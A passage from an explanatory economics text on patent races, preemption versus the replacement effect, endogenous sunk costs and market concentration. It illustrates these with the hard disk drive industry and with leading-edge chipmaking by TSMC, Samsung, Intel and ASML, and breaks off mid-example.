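Suppose the patent is worth 100, and taking one step costs 10 while taking two at once costs 30. The leader has one step to go and the follower has two. If the leader were certain to take one step, the follower would pay 30 to catch up, for an even chance of winning, worth 50. If the leader were certain to take two, the follower would quit, and the leader would have spent an extra 20 unnecessarily. Both firms therefore randomize. In equilibrium, the leader takes two steps 40% of the time, and the follower tries to catch up 40% of the time and otherwise quits. The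 follower wins 12% of these races. It gains nothing on average, but it reduces the leader's expected gain from 90 to 70.

A follower two steps behind cannot catch up before the leader notices, so it quits. The shorter the delay before the leader notices a follower's progress, the smaller the gap the follower can close unseen, and with no delay any head start is decisive. Secrecy about research therefore helps keep a race competitive, and firms that can watch each other closely may compete less.

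Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, reports further models, some of them joint work with Christopher Harris. In these models, firms compete hardest when they are close together, and a firm that is far enough ahead can act almost as if it had no rival. Whether a firm is far enough ahead depends on each firm's progress, how efficiently it does research, how patient it is and how much it wants the prize.

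Some evidence suggests that followers keep competing after a rival takes the lead. *Competition Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* (2023) cites three studies, by Khanna, Lerner, and Czarnitzki and Kraft, in which firms that were behind had a stronger incentive to innovate than firms defending a lead. These results are consistent with races in which leapfrogging is possible, but hard to reconcile with followers giving up as soon as a rival gets ahead. However, studies of active competitors may miss the firms that a rival's head start kept from entering.

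### Whether the incumbent or the entrant wants the prize more

A firm that already controls the market may have a lead before any research begins, if wanting the prize more counts as a lead. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued this in 1982, and Vickers presents their reasoning as an auction for a patent.

Suppose a monopolist earns 100 in total. If an outsider wins a patent, it will enter the market and the two firms will earn 40 each. The patent is therefore worth 40 to the entrant and 60 to the incumbent, which would otherwise fall from 100 to 40. The incumbent can outbid the entrant by paying about 40, which keeps its monopoly and leaves it about 20 better off than if it had let the entrant in, even if it never uses the patent.

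The general condition is that a monopoly earns more than two competing firms earn together. This condition usually holds because competition tends to lower total profit, and Gilbert and Newbery's argument became a leading explanation of why monopolies persist.

Using patents to block entry can also fail when the entrant has more than one way in, because the incumbent has to block them all. If either of two patents would let the entrant into the market, the incumbent must pay 40 for each, or 80 in total, to avoid losing 60. Vickers also points out that when several firms share the market, each would like another to pay for keeping outsiders away.

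Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, raised a different objection. If the winner can sell the patent or license it exclusively, the market can end up as a monopoly whichever firm makes the discovery. The incumbent then has no special reason to win the race, and the firm that is better at research wins it. Vickers thought the objection mattered little in practice, because competition authorities would rarely allow a sale that restored a monopoly.

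The more basic challenge is that an incumbent's existing profits reduce what it gains from an invention. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006) traces this argument to Kenneth Arrow, who in 1962 compared a secure monopolist with a firm in a competitive industry. Both can invent a cheaper way of making the same product. The competitive firm earns no more than a normal return beforehand, so everything it makes from the invention is a gain. The monopolist gains only the difference between its new profit and its old one. Jean Tirole later named this the replacement effect, because the monopolist's new profit partly replaces profit it already had.

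Arrow's monopolist had no rival in research. *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (Reinganum, 1983) applies the replacement effect to a race between firms. In its model, spending more raises a firm's chance of making the discovery in any given year but never guarantees it. The incumbent keeps earning its old profit until one of the firms succeeds, so spending more on research tends to end that income sooner.

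Suppose a new product would make the old one worthless and is worth 100 to whichever firm discovers it. The old product earns the incumbent 3 a year until then, and the interest rate is 5%. A firm's yearly cost rises with the square of its yearly chance of discovery, so that a 5% chance costs 1.25 and a 10% chance costs 5. In equilibrium the incumbent spends about 1.9 a year and the entrant about 2.8, so the entrant makes the discovery 55% of the time. Without the old product's profit, both firms would spend the same amount and be equally likely to make the discovery.

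The two models disagree mainly because the incumbent expects different things if it holds back. In Gilbert and Newbery's auction, an entrant that wins the patent is certain to enter, so holding back does not save the old monopoly. In Reinganum's race, holding back may preserve the old profit for years. Vickers adds that the order of moves also matters. The auction gives much the same result as letting the incumbent commit its spending first, whereas Reinganum's firms choose at the same time. Gilbert and Newbery themselves gave an example with simultaneous choices and no technical uncertainty in which the challenger was more likely to win.

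Which firm has the stronger incentive to innovate also depends on the size of the innovation. If an entrant wins with a minor improvement, the incumbent stays in the market and the two firms compete. The incumbent therefore has a strong motive to innovate first and protect its monopoly, as Gilbert and Newbery argued. A radical innovation gives the whole market to whichever firm wins. The prize is then the same for both, and their incentives differ only because the incumbent would be replacing profits it already earns (the replacement effect).

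Arrow's comparison for cheaper production does not fully apply to new products, because a monopolist can keep selling the old product beside the new one. *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that in one such model, a monopolist has more to gain from a new product than a firm that would have to compete with the old one, if the new product is of higher quality. Theory alone therefore cannot settle which firm will move first, and answering that requires evidence from industries where both had the chance to do so.

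### Hard disk drives

Makers of hard disk drives, which store a computer's data on spinning disks, had that chance several times. The disks shrank from 14 inches across to 8, 5.25, 3.5 and then 2.5. With each new size, firms had to find a workable arrangement of parts, build new assembly lines and learn to produce in volume.

In *The Innovator's Dilemma*, Christensen (1997) studied the disk drive industry because its generations pass quickly, like those of the fruit flies that geneticists study. He saw leading firms fail repeatedly when a smaller drive arrived. He argued that they failed because they were well run and listened to their best customers, who had no use for a small drive that held less data. Newcomers sold the small drives to makers of smaller computers, and were ahead by the time the drives were good enough for the original customers.

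Economists had other candidates. Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator’s Dilemma*, set out to measure three of them using data on drive makers from 1981 to 1998:

- cannibalization, the business name for the replacement effect, which should slow incumbents down because new drives take sales from their old ones
- preemption, which should speed them up, because adopting early leaves less room for entrants
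- the sunk cost of adopting the new technology, which might be higher or lower for an incumbent than for an entrant

In a 2011 draft of the study, Igami found that across all the changes in drive size, only about half of the incumbents ever adopted the next generation, and those that did were about two years behind the entrants. For the main analysis he chose the move from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives, because both went into desktop computers and competed for the same buyers. In earlier changes, the new drive often went into a different kind of computer, so an incumbent might have been slow to adopt it only because it served another market.

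Company accounts don't show how much a firm worries about losing sales of its old product, so Igami had to infer the three forces from what firms did. He estimated how readily buyers switched between the two sizes and used that to calculate how much profit a firm would make against any given set of competitors. He then estimated the adoption costs under which the firms' actual decisions to enter, leave, adopt or wait were most likely, assuming that each firm looked ahead and considered its rivals' plans.

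Incumbents had lower costs of adopting the new drives than entrants did. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan, 2021) reports that Igami's estimates of the sunk cost of adoption range from $0.6 billion to $1.6 billion, about what a specialised drive maker such as Seagate spent on research and development in a year. Experience with the old drives seems to have helped with the new ones. High internal costs of change therefore do not explain why established firms adopted late.

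Igami next used the model to simulate the industry with one motive removed at a time. To remove cannibalization, he split each incumbent into two independent firms, one that kept the old drives and one that could make the new ones without regard to the first. The gap between incumbents and entrants in adopting the new drive shrank by 57%. To remove preemption, he had incumbents plan as though their own adoption would not affect what entrants did. The number of incumbents that eventually made the new drive fell by 38%.

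Both motives therefore influenced incumbents, but the replacement effect was stronger. Incumbents had reason to forestall entrants, as Gilbert and Newbery argued, and could adopt the new technology at lower cost. They still moved later, which is closer to Reinganum's prediction.

The case is an imperfect test of Gilbert and Newbery, however, because their incumbent is a monopolist that can close the market by winning one patent. The disk-drive industry had more than 100 firms at its peak in the late 1980s, and no single incumbent could have kept newcomers out by adopting early. An incumbent that gave up its old profits to discourage entry would have shared the benefit with every other established firm, so a monopolist, with more to gain, might have moved faster.

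The 57% estimate also depends on the model's assumptions. Aguirregabiria and colleagues point out that the model leaves out differences in market share between firms of the same type, so a large producer of 5.25-inch drives in the model has no more to lose than a small one. The model also assumes that firms decide in a fixed order each year, although Igami's cost estimates changed little when he varied the order. Other causes could explain up to 43% of the gap, so Christensen's explanation may still account for some of it. The two explanations also overlap, since the customers who want the old product provide the profit that a firm is reluctant to replace.

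The disk-drive makers are an exception to the head-start theory. The incumbents had experience and lower costs, which in the 1983 model would have discouraged their followers. But that model assumes the prize is worth the same to both firms. A firm that is ahead in ability but has less to gain may wait, and its rivals can then overtake it without any luck in research.

### From more than 100 drive makers to three

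Although newcomers had succeeded, many of the firms that entered the industry during the 1980s later left. Igami's *Industry Dynamics of Offshoring* attributes this shakeout mainly to the move of production abroad, an explanation based more on manufacturing costs than on who reached a new disk size first. The industry still became concentrated slowly, and in 1998 the largest maker had less than 20% of the market.

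Igami and Uetake (2020), in *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics*, follow the hard disk drive industry from 1996 to 2016, as it shrank from about a dozen global producers to three. They estimate that adding a rival to a very concentrated market makes firms innovate more, but that the effect levels off after the first few rivals. This suggests that an industry could lose many of its firms without losing much innovation, until only a handful were left.

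In a 2019 talk, Igami explained that a firm is more willing to enter a market and pay for research if it might later be able to sell itself to a competitor. Banning mergers would remove that incentive, while permissive rules would keep it but leave fewer competitors. Igami summarized the published results as showing that the usual practice of blocking mergers once three or fewer firms remain strikes roughly the right balance. A 2016 draft by Igami and Uetake had put the best threshold at five or fewer, so the exact number is less certain than the trade-off.

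The last round of mergers, in 2012, took the industry from five firms to three. *Mergers and Innovation* (Bennato, Davies and colleagues, 2018) compared four measures of innovation before and after that round: research spending, patents, the number of new models and their prices. The version published in 2021 reports that the changes differed substantially among the surviving firms.

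## Entry costs that rise because firms compete

The number of disk-drive makers fell partly because they bought one another. A market can also stay in few hands without mergers if firms keep raising the amount each must spend to compete. In the earlier market calculations, the cost of a chip factory did not depend on competition between firms. The economist John Sutton argued in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) that firms in many industries drive up the cost of entry as they compete.

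Sutton distinguished two kinds of sunk cost. Technology or law sets exogenous sunk costs, such as a licence fee or the cost of building a plant of the smallest efficient size. Firms set endogenous sunk costs themselves as they compete, mainly by spending on advertising and research that make buyers willing to pay more. A growing market has room for more firms if the cost of entry stays the same, but it may not if existing firms respond by spending more.

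### The condition that fixes the number of firms

As before, the number of firms, *n*, is the largest at which each firm's earnings still cover the entry cost, *F*. *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare* (Ford and Stern, 2011) gives a simple version of this condition, which assumes identical firms, Cournot competition, and buyers who spend the same total, *S*, whatever the price.

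If *n* firms split total sales *S* equally, each has sales of *S*/*n*. After production costs, each firm keeps a fraction 1/*n* of its sales. This fraction falls as *n* rises because a firm with more rivals has less power over the price. Each firm therefore earns *S*/*n*² before paying the entry cost *F*, so at most √(*S*/*F*) firms can cover that cost.

The market supports ten firms when *S* is 100 and *F* is 1, and twenty if *S* grows to 400. The number doubles instead of quadrupling because the extra competition cuts each firm's margin from 10% of sales to 5%. But if the larger market also leads every firm to spend four times as much on research, *F* rises to 4 and the market still supports only ten firms, because the square root of 400/4 is 10. Each firm sells four times as much as before and spends all the extra earnings on research.

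So far the fourfold rise in *F* is an assumption. *Entry Games and Free Entry Equilibria* (2019) presents Schmalensee's 1992 model, in which spending rises with the size of the market. Prices stay fixed and firms compete for customers by advertising, though the same arithmetic applies to research that improves a product. A firm that spends *A* gets a share of customers proportional to *A* raised to the power *γ*, where *γ* measures how strongly customers respond to spending. If *γ* is 1.25, a firm that spends twice as much as a rival attracts about 2.4 times as many customers.

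In equilibrium, each firm spends a fraction *γ*(*n* − 1)/*n*² of the market's total margin (all firms' sales minus their production costs). In the table, each firm also pays a fixed entry cost of 1.

| Market's total margin | Firms if spending won no customers | Firms if *γ* is 1.25 | Each firm's spending to win customers | Each firm's profit after all costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 4 | 23.4 | 0.6 |
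| 400 | 400 | 4 | 93.8 | 5.3 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 4 | 2,344 | 155 |

A fifth firm stays out at every market size. With five firms, each would receive a fifth of the total margin and spend all of that share on winning customers, leaving nothing for the entry cost. When *γ* is between 1 and 2, the number of firms cannot exceed *γ*/(*γ* − 1), however large the market grows. That limit is 5 here, and it would be 3 if *γ* were 1.5. If *γ* is 1 or less, customers respond too weakly for firms to keep raising their spending, and the number of firms rises with market size.

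The four firms in the largest market make a good profit that no newcomer competes away. This situation counts as a barrier to entry by Bain's definition but not by Stigler's.

### A floor under concentration

These numbers depend on a particular formula for market shares. Sutton wanted a result that did not, so he looked for a level below which concentration cannot fall. *Market Structure* (Sutton 2007) reviews fifteen years of work on this approach. *Where Are We in the Competition-Innovation Debate?* summarizes its assumptions as free entry, a sunk cost of entry and no entrant that makes a loss. The approach also requires knowing how much a firm in the industry would earn if it greatly outspent everyone else.

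Suppose a firm that spends twice as much on research as any rival is sure to earn 20% of total market sales, before subtracting its research spending. If the biggest spender spends 5% of market sales on research, a newcomer could spend 10% and earn 20%, so somebody would. Outspending the leader stops being profitable only when the leader spends at least 10% of market sales. A firm that spends that much needs at least 10% of the market's sales to avoid a loss. This reasoning holds for a market of any size, so growth alone cannot break the industry up into ever smaller firms.

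The reasoning does assume that a newcomer with enough money can buy the better product, which is doubtful in chipmaking.

Sutton tested his theory on twenty food and drink markets in six countries. Advertising is the main endogenous cost in these markets, and he found that those with heavy advertising stayed concentrated even in large countries. Chemicals differ because a producer of a standard chemical gains little by spending more on its plant than the engineering requires. UCLA Anderson Review describes a study by Lieberman that took plant costs from an engineering handbook and found more producers where demand was larger.

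Rising concentration need not hurt buyers. In Ford and Stern's example, the market has room for just over three firms (counting fractions) at the size where firms start to compete on quality. As the market grows further, that number falls towards 2.6. Prices rise, but quality rises faster, so buyers get more quality for each dollar. But the example assumes that entry removes all profit, and buyers would gain less if the firms kept some of it, as they do in the table.

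Sutton's simplest models assume identical firms, so they do not explain which firms end up in the market. *Customer Capital and Dynamic Barriers to Entry*, a theoretical paper from January 2026, adds customers who are slow to change supplier. Investing in quality is then profitable only for a firm that already has many customers. Early entrants gain enough customers to invest, but late entrants may never do so and settle for a basic product. A firm that enters early and plans to invest may even prefer a market with high fixed costs, because fewer rivals will follow it.

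### Fewer chipmakers at each generation

Chipmakers build circuits on thin silicon discs called wafers, then cut each wafer into chips. Every few years they introduce a process that fits more transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, into the same area. They name each process after a length in nanometres (billionths of a metre), with smaller numbers for newer processes, but the names no longer match any measurement on the chip. According to Yole Group's *Capacity, geography and the rise of advanced nodes in the semiconductor industry*, Intel's 18A process, nominally 1.8nm, performs much like the 3nm processes of its Taiwanese rival TSMC. Counts of firms at each process generation are therefore approximate.

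Intel opened a factory for 45nm chips in Arizona in 2007 at a cost of $3 billion. In 2018 TSMC began building a complex for 5nm chips in Taiwan that it expected to cost more than NT$500 billion, or about $17 billion. Newer factories also tend to be bigger, so it helps to divide the cost by capacity. TSMC's first plan for a 5nm factory in Arizona, announced in 2020, was to spend $12 billion on capacity for 20,000 wafers a month, or $600,000 per wafer of monthly capacity.

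Factories for older processes cost much less. TSMC and its smaller Taiwanese competitor UMC are foundries, companies that make chips to other companies' designs. Tom's Hardware's *The trailing edge foundry roadmap examined* reports that UMC spent $5 billion on a factory in Singapore for 22nm and 28nm chips, with an initial capacity of 30,000 wafers a month. That is about $167,000 per wafer of monthly capacity. Higher building costs in America explain some of the gap.

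A firm at the front also has to keep building. Evertiq gives an estimate of $27.5 billion for TSMC's capital spending in 2021 alone.

Intel began selling 14nm chips in 2014, and at least five other companies eventually produced chips of that generation: Samsung, TSMC, GlobalFoundries, UMC and SMIC, China's largest foundry. The Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle* (2023) counted only TSMC, Samsung and Intel as able to produce chips below 10nm at commercial scale, though SMIC has made 7nm-class chips with older equipment. The same three companies have reached the 2nm class. Tom's Hardware's *Leading-edge foundry roadmaps for TSMC, Intel and Samsung* dates the start of production to mid-2025 for Samsung, November 2025 for Intel and December 2025 for TSMC. Intel started on development lines, and Samsung's process may be a renamed 3nm one, so only TSMC clearly started making 2nm chips at full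 scale.

The firms that dropped out mostly gave commercial reasons. Texas Instruments announced in 2007 that it would leave the development of processes beyond 45nm to foundries. GlobalFoundries lasted longer, with the combined resources of several chipmakers. According to Communications of the ACM, it started in 2009 with the factories of AMD, Intel's main competitor in processors, then acquired the Singaporean foundry Chartered and, in 2015, IBM's chip manufacturing business. IBM had agreed to pay GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take over that business.

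In August 2018, GlobalFoundries indefinitely suspended work on its 7nm process. Its chief executive, Tom Caulfield, said that designing for a new process cost customers so much that most wanted to get more out of existing processes, and fewer were designing for the newest one. In the formula, a follower faced a smaller *S* as well as a larger *F*. UMC also decided not to compete at the leading edge and said it wanted a better return on its investment.

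Costs rise partly because smaller transistors are harder to make, and even a monopolist would have to pay more for them. But a chipmaker can stay in business without the newest process, as GlobalFoundries and UMC have done. Firms pay for it because it lets them charge more. According to Evertiq, TSMC earned an average of $1,634 per wafer in 2020, 66% more than GlobalFoundries and more than twice as much as UMC or SMIC. Those averages cover different mixes of products, but they fit Sutton's account of firms that spend to offer something buyers value more.

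World chip sales also rose from about $200 billion in 2000 to more than $600 billion in 2024, but the number of firms at the frontier did not increase. If entry costs had not changed, the square-root formula would predict about 70% more firms.

Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022, is trying to enter directly at 2nm. It estimated that it would need about ¥5 trillion, or more than $30 billion, to start mass production in 2027. Its eight founding corporate shareholders invested a total of ¥7.3 billion, so the project has depended heavily on the Japanese government. TSMC entered more easily in 1987. According to Communications of the ACM, it began with older, less profitable technologies and work that the leading companies had turned down, and by 2000 it was close behind them. TSMC could fund each step with earnings from the previous one, whereas Rapidus has to pay for the latest process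 before it has any sales.

### How EUV machines came to have one supplier

The pattern is more extreme among the companies that supply chipmakers with equipment. A lithography machine uses light to project a circuit pattern onto a wafer, and shorter wavelengths can draw finer lines. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5nm, compared with 193nm for the most advanced machines before them. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machines have to work in a vacuum and steer the light with mirrors. They make the light by firing a laser at tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells EUV machines for chip production.

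EUV research began outside ASML. In 1992 Intel's chief executive, Andy Grove, agreed to spend $200 million on it when many engineers thought the technique was impossible, according to Asia Business Daily's *EUV Adoption Abandonment 'Butterfly Effect'... The Beginning of US Advanced Semiconductor Retreat*. Nikon, then a leading Japanese maker of lithography machines, declined to invest.

Intel could not build lithography machines itself, and Japanese competition had ruined the main American firms that made them. US government laboratories owned much of the underlying science. Officials did not want Japanese firms to have it, and they hesitated to share it even with ASML, which had only about 10% of the lithography market. Intel and other American chipmakers pressed the government to let ASML buy SVG, an American lithography company, and the purchase went through in 2001.

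ASML delivered its first EUV prototypes to research centres in 2006, but chipmakers did not use EUV for volume production until around 2019. ASML says it spent more than €6 billion on EUV research over 17 years. Its customers shared the risk. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung together bought 23% of the company for about €3.9 billion and promised another €1.4 billion over five years for research on EUV and larger wafers. A chipmaker whose future processes depend on one machine has good reason to help pay for it, but much less reason to pay for a second version from another supplier.

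Nikon later built an experimental EUV machine but never sold one for production. Canon, the other large Japanese maker, turned to nanoimprint lithography, which presses a pattern onto the wafer like a stamp. Canon put a nanoimprint machine on sale in 2023, but none of the three leading logic chipmakers has replaced EUV with it.

Only a few companies buy EUV machines, which cost up to 500 billion won (nearly $400 million) each, according to Asia Business Daily. A second supplier would have to spend billions on development and then split those few customers with ASML. This market closely resembles the one with room for one factory, except that the cost of entry grew over decades of research.

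China has the strongest motive to pay for a second supplier of EUV machines, because export controls stop ASML from selling them there. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype earlier that year with the help of former ASML engineers. The prototype generated EUV light but had not produced a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

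### Whether money or know-how keeps firms out

If expertise were the main obstacle, an entrant could spend as much as the leaders and still fail. Tom's Hardware attributes the small number of leading chipmakers to capital, expertise and experience, which leaves open how much each matters.

The best evidence that entry depends on know-how comes from comparing countries. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024) found no country outside the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. South Korea and Taiwan obtained it through foreign investment, joint research and licences. China followed similar policies, and its estimated subsidies were in line with other countries' after adjusting for market size. Yet it has struggled to reach the frontier, which Goldberg and colleagues attribute to poorer access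 to foreign technology.

The subsidy figures are uncertain, partly because the trade-policy database used to estimate them leaves out much of the Chinese government's financial support. But if China spent more than estimated, the case for know-how is stronger, because even the larger sum was not enough.

Governments and firms can also control who gets the knowledge. Goldberg and colleagues suggest that chip designers and equipment suppliers carry it between countries as they work with different manufacturers, and point out that firms can withhold it. Nikon had long experience of making lithography machines, but American policy kept it away from research that ASML could use.

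GlobalFoundries is the best evidence that money can be the obstacle even when a company has the know-how. It had engineers from AMD and IBM and was developing a 7nm process, but it stopped because it did not expect enough customers to recover the investment. UMC's strategy suggests that a company may lack both money and know-how. According to Tom's Hardware, UMC now devotes most of its research spending to a 12nm process that it is developing with Intel, for production in Intel's Arizona factories from 2027. The partnership gives UMC a more advanced process and American production without the cost of building its own factory there.

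The two explanations overlap because firms acquire most of their know-how by spending on research and production, which Sutton's theory can count as an endogenous sunk cost. The simple models leave out the time this learning takes. A government can supply the money for a factory in a year, but it cannot reproduce 17 years of failed prototypes and gradual improvements that quickly. An entrant may therefore need a partner that is willing to share what it has learned.

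Rapidus has such a partner in IBM, which licensed it 2nm technology, and it can buy machines from ASML. In July 2025 it announced that it had made working 2nm transistors. It still has to produce chips reliably in large numbers, which will test its know-how. It must then find enough customers to cover the cost, the problem that led GlobalFoundries to give up.

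## Why the first chipmaker to adopt a technology did not always win

Samsung has twice put a major chipmaking technology into production before TSMC, yet its share of the foundry business has fallen while TSMC's has grown. The "first" chipmaker can mean the first to announce a technology, to use it in chips for sale, or to make those chips reliably in large numbers.

In October 2018, Samsung announced that it had started making wafers on a 7nm process that used EUV lithography (Samsung, 2018). Some chip layers that needed up to four masks (the plates that carry the circuit pattern) on older machines needed only one with EUV. Samsung was the first chipmaker to use EUV in production, but TSMC had been the first to mass-produce 7nm chips, which it began doing that spring without EUV.

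Samsung also started small, using EUV for only some layers in a factory that still had plenty of older equipment (Tallis and Shilov, 2018, *Samsung Starts Mass Production of Chips Using Its 7nm EUV Process Tech*). Samsung expected a line designed for EUV to reach high volume in 2020. WikiChip Fuse's *VLSI 2018* (2018) reported that people at a conference that year gave widely different dates for large-scale production, and that Samsung's own engineers disagreed. Samsung was also preparing an 8nm process without EUV for about the same time, apparently as a backup. TSMC brought an EUV version of its 7nm process into production in 2019, so Samsung's lead lasted about a year at most.

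Samsung had a longer lead with gate-all-around transistors, which it put into production in 2022. A transistor's gate switches the current on and off. In the older design the gate touches the current's path on three sides, and in the new one it surrounds the path, which reduces leakage. TSMC kept the older design for its 3nm process and adopted the new one only with its 2nm process, which it began producing in late 2025.

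### What the market shares measure

In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC had 72.5% of the world's foundry revenue, Samsung had 5.9% and SMIC had 5.4%, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). TSMC's lead has widened quickly. The table also includes earlier TrendForce figures, reported in Asia Business Daily's *TSMC Leads Foundry Market with 62% Share in Q2* and Evertiq's *2Q25 foundry revenue surges 14.6%* (2025), and separate estimates from Counterpoint Research's *Global Semiconductor Foundry Market Share*.

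| Second quarter of | TSMC (TrendForce) | Samsung (TrendForce) | TSMC (Counterpoint) | Samsung (Counterpoint) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 62% | 11.5% | 65% | 10% |
| 2025 | 70.2% | 7.3% | 71% | 8% |
| 2026 | 72.5% | 5.9% | 73% | about 7% |

Samsung's quarterly foundry revenue rose slightly in the last of these years, from $3.16 billion to $3.26 billion, but TrendForce's market-share figures imply that the whole market grew from about $43 billion to $55 billion. TSMC took roughly four-fifths of the increase, largely because companies that design AI processors filled its 3nm, 4nm and 5nm production lines.

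The shares cover foundry revenue from every process, including very old ones. SMIC earns almost as much as Samsung without being at the frontier, since export controls prevent it from buying EUV machines. The figures also leave out most of what chipmakers produce for themselves. TrendForce (2026) excludes System LSI, Samsung's chip-design business, whereas Counterpoint has included foundry work for Samsung's own chips, which may be why its figures for Samsung are higher. Intel is not in TrendForce's top ten. Its foundry division had revenue of $6.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twice Samsung's figure for the previous quarter, but Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026) notes that this includes sales to other parts of Intel.

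### Why Samsung's early start did not win more customers

The most direct evidence concerns yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Suppose a wafer has room for 300 chips, and a foundry with an 80% yield charges $30,000 for it. The customer gets 240 working chips at $125 each. A rival with a 60% yield would have to charge $22,500 per wafer to match that price per chip, and one with a 30% yield would have to charge $11,250, although its factory costs about as much to run.

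TSMC charges about $30,000 for a 2nm wafer, according to *三星电子2纳米良率接近60%，剑指台积电力争科技巨头订单* (Bao Yilong 鲍奕龙, 2026), which relays reporting by the Korean outlet ChosunBiz. ChosunBiz's unnamed industry sources put Samsung's 2nm yield at about 30% in mid-2025, above 50% in January 2026 and close to 60% by September. These estimates are rough because yield also depends on the chip's size and design. If they are about right, Samsung was still discarding most of its 2nm chips in mid-2025, three years after it first used gate-all-around transistors, so its head start had not given it a mature process.

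Adopting a technology early could itself cause low yield. In 2018 suppliers did not yet have suitable machines for inspecting EUV masks, so Samsung built its own. It also planned to start EUV production without pellicles, the thin films that keep dust off a mask, because the available ones blocked too much light. A speck of dust on a mask can spoil the same spot on every chip printed with it. Early adoption is a weaker explanation for Samsung's difficulties with gate-all-around transistors, because Samsung had three more years than TSMC to solve them.

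Customers' trust matters because a customer designs its chip for one foundry's process and cannot quickly move the design elsewhere. Late production therefore delays the customer's product. Samsung's 2nm phone processor used more power than Qualcomm's latest chip in some tests, and Bao reports that Samsung has since moved engineers to work on power use and heat to reassure large customers.

It is hard to tell whether customers avoided Samsung out of distrust or as a sensible response to its poor yields. Recent orders suggest that they will return if yields improve or TSMC has no spare capacity. Samsung won a $16.5 billion contract from Tesla (Tom's Hardware, *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined*). In July 2026, it told investors that it expected the number of its 2nm projects to more than double that year (Chen, 2026, *Samsung foundry to double 2nm design wins in 2026 on Broadcom talks*). By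 December, Amazon and Google were reportedly considering Samsung because TSMC was short of 2nm capacity (Lee, 2026, *TSMC’s 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key*). These companies may still regard Samsung as a second choice.

TSMC's policy of not competing with its customers may also have helped. It sells no chips of its own, whereas Samsung sells phones and phone processors, and Intel sells processors for computers and servers. A company that hires Samsung or Intel may have to show its plans to a rival. The policy alone cannot explain TSMC's lead, because UMC and GlobalFoundries also work mainly for outside customers and each have less than 4% of the market. Some companies also hire a rival despite the risk. Qualcomm, which sells phone processors, agreed in 2018 to use Samsung's EUV process.

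Finally, Samsung could not keep EUV to itself. ASML sells the machines to any chipmaker that can pay and that governments allow it to supply. In Samsung's 2018 announcement, an ASML executive said ASML was working with Samsung "and other leading chip makers". TSMC could therefore buy EUV machines after Samsung had discovered many of the early problems and ASML had improved the equipment. In the earlier calculations, going first was profitable because a follower had to spend extra to catch up, whereas TSMC may have spent less by following.

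Samsung's lead was short because it and TSMC shared a supplier, but that supplier gave TSMC no technology that Samsung lacked. Samsung's lower yields better explain why it fell behind, and the boom in AI processors then increased TSMC's advantage.

### Intel was late with EUV and early with its successor

Intel paid for EUV research in the 1990s but was slow to use the machines. It developed its 10nm process without them while aiming for an unusually large increase in the number of transistors per chip. It had planned to sell 10nm chips in 2016 but did not ship them in volume until 2019. Cutress (2026), in *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon*, attributes years of delay to Intel's caution about EUV. That cannot be the whole explanation, because TSMC's first 7nm process did not use EUV either, and it arrived earlier with a similar density. TSMC could safely wait for EUV because it had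 a working process in the meantime.

Intel has taken the opposite approach to the next generation of EUV machines, called High-NA. NA stands for numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the machine's optics can gather. Raising it from 0.33 to 0.55 lets a machine print details about a third smaller in one exposure. Each High-NA machine costs about $380 million, two to three times as much as an ordinary EUV machine. It can print only half the area at a time, so a very large chip has to be printed in two halves.

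Cutress cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that one High-NA exposure costs about two and a half times as much as an ordinary one, so it raises the cost by a quarter when it replaces two ordinary exposures and lowers it by a sixth when it replaces three. SemiAnalysis expected High-NA to become cheaper for most layers only around 2030. TSMC has bought High-NA machines for testing but is not using them for its 2nm process or the one after it.

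In April 2024 Intel finished assembling the first commercial High-NA machine and called itself the industry's "first mover". In July 2026 it became the first to use the technology in volume production, for some layers of some of its notebook processors. Yields matched those of ordinary EUV machines, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). By September Intel had put more than a million wafers through High-NA machines, about three-quarters of the world total (Amir, *Intel says it has already passed a million High-NA EUV wafers*, 2026). Intel's count includes wafers used for tests and research, so it does not show how many became products.

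Intel has limited the risk by qualifying the same layers on both types of machine. Its 18A process does not need High-NA, so a problem with the new machines would not stop production. Intel is using them to gain experience before later processes, such as the planned 14A, depend on them more.

The commercial results are still poor. Intel cut the cost of making 18A chips by 40%, but its foundry division lost $1.9 billion and had not finished its work for outside customers (Hsiao, 2026, *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss*). The division lost about 28 cents per dollar of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, while TSMC (2026) forecast an operating profit of 56 to 58 cents per dollar for the same quarter. The comparison is rough because Intel's revenue includes internal sales. High-NA affects too few layers to have caused the loss, and Intel can profit from the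 experiment only if it helps with 14A, which Intel plans to mass-produce after 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected* reports early progress, although the source is Intel's finance chief.

### When a later adopter does better

In the adoption models described earlier, the technology becomes cheaper with time but not better. *Better Late than Early* (Dutta, Lach and Rustichini, 1993) models a technology whose quality improves. Each of two firms can adopt it once, and a firm that waits can sell a better version.

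Suppose a crude version is ready now and a mature one will be ready in five years. Adoption is free, and the interest rate is 10%. A firm that sells the crude version without a rival earns 4 a year. Once a rival sells the mature version, the rival earns 10 a year and the early firm earns 1. If both firms sold the same version, they would undercut each other and earn nothing.

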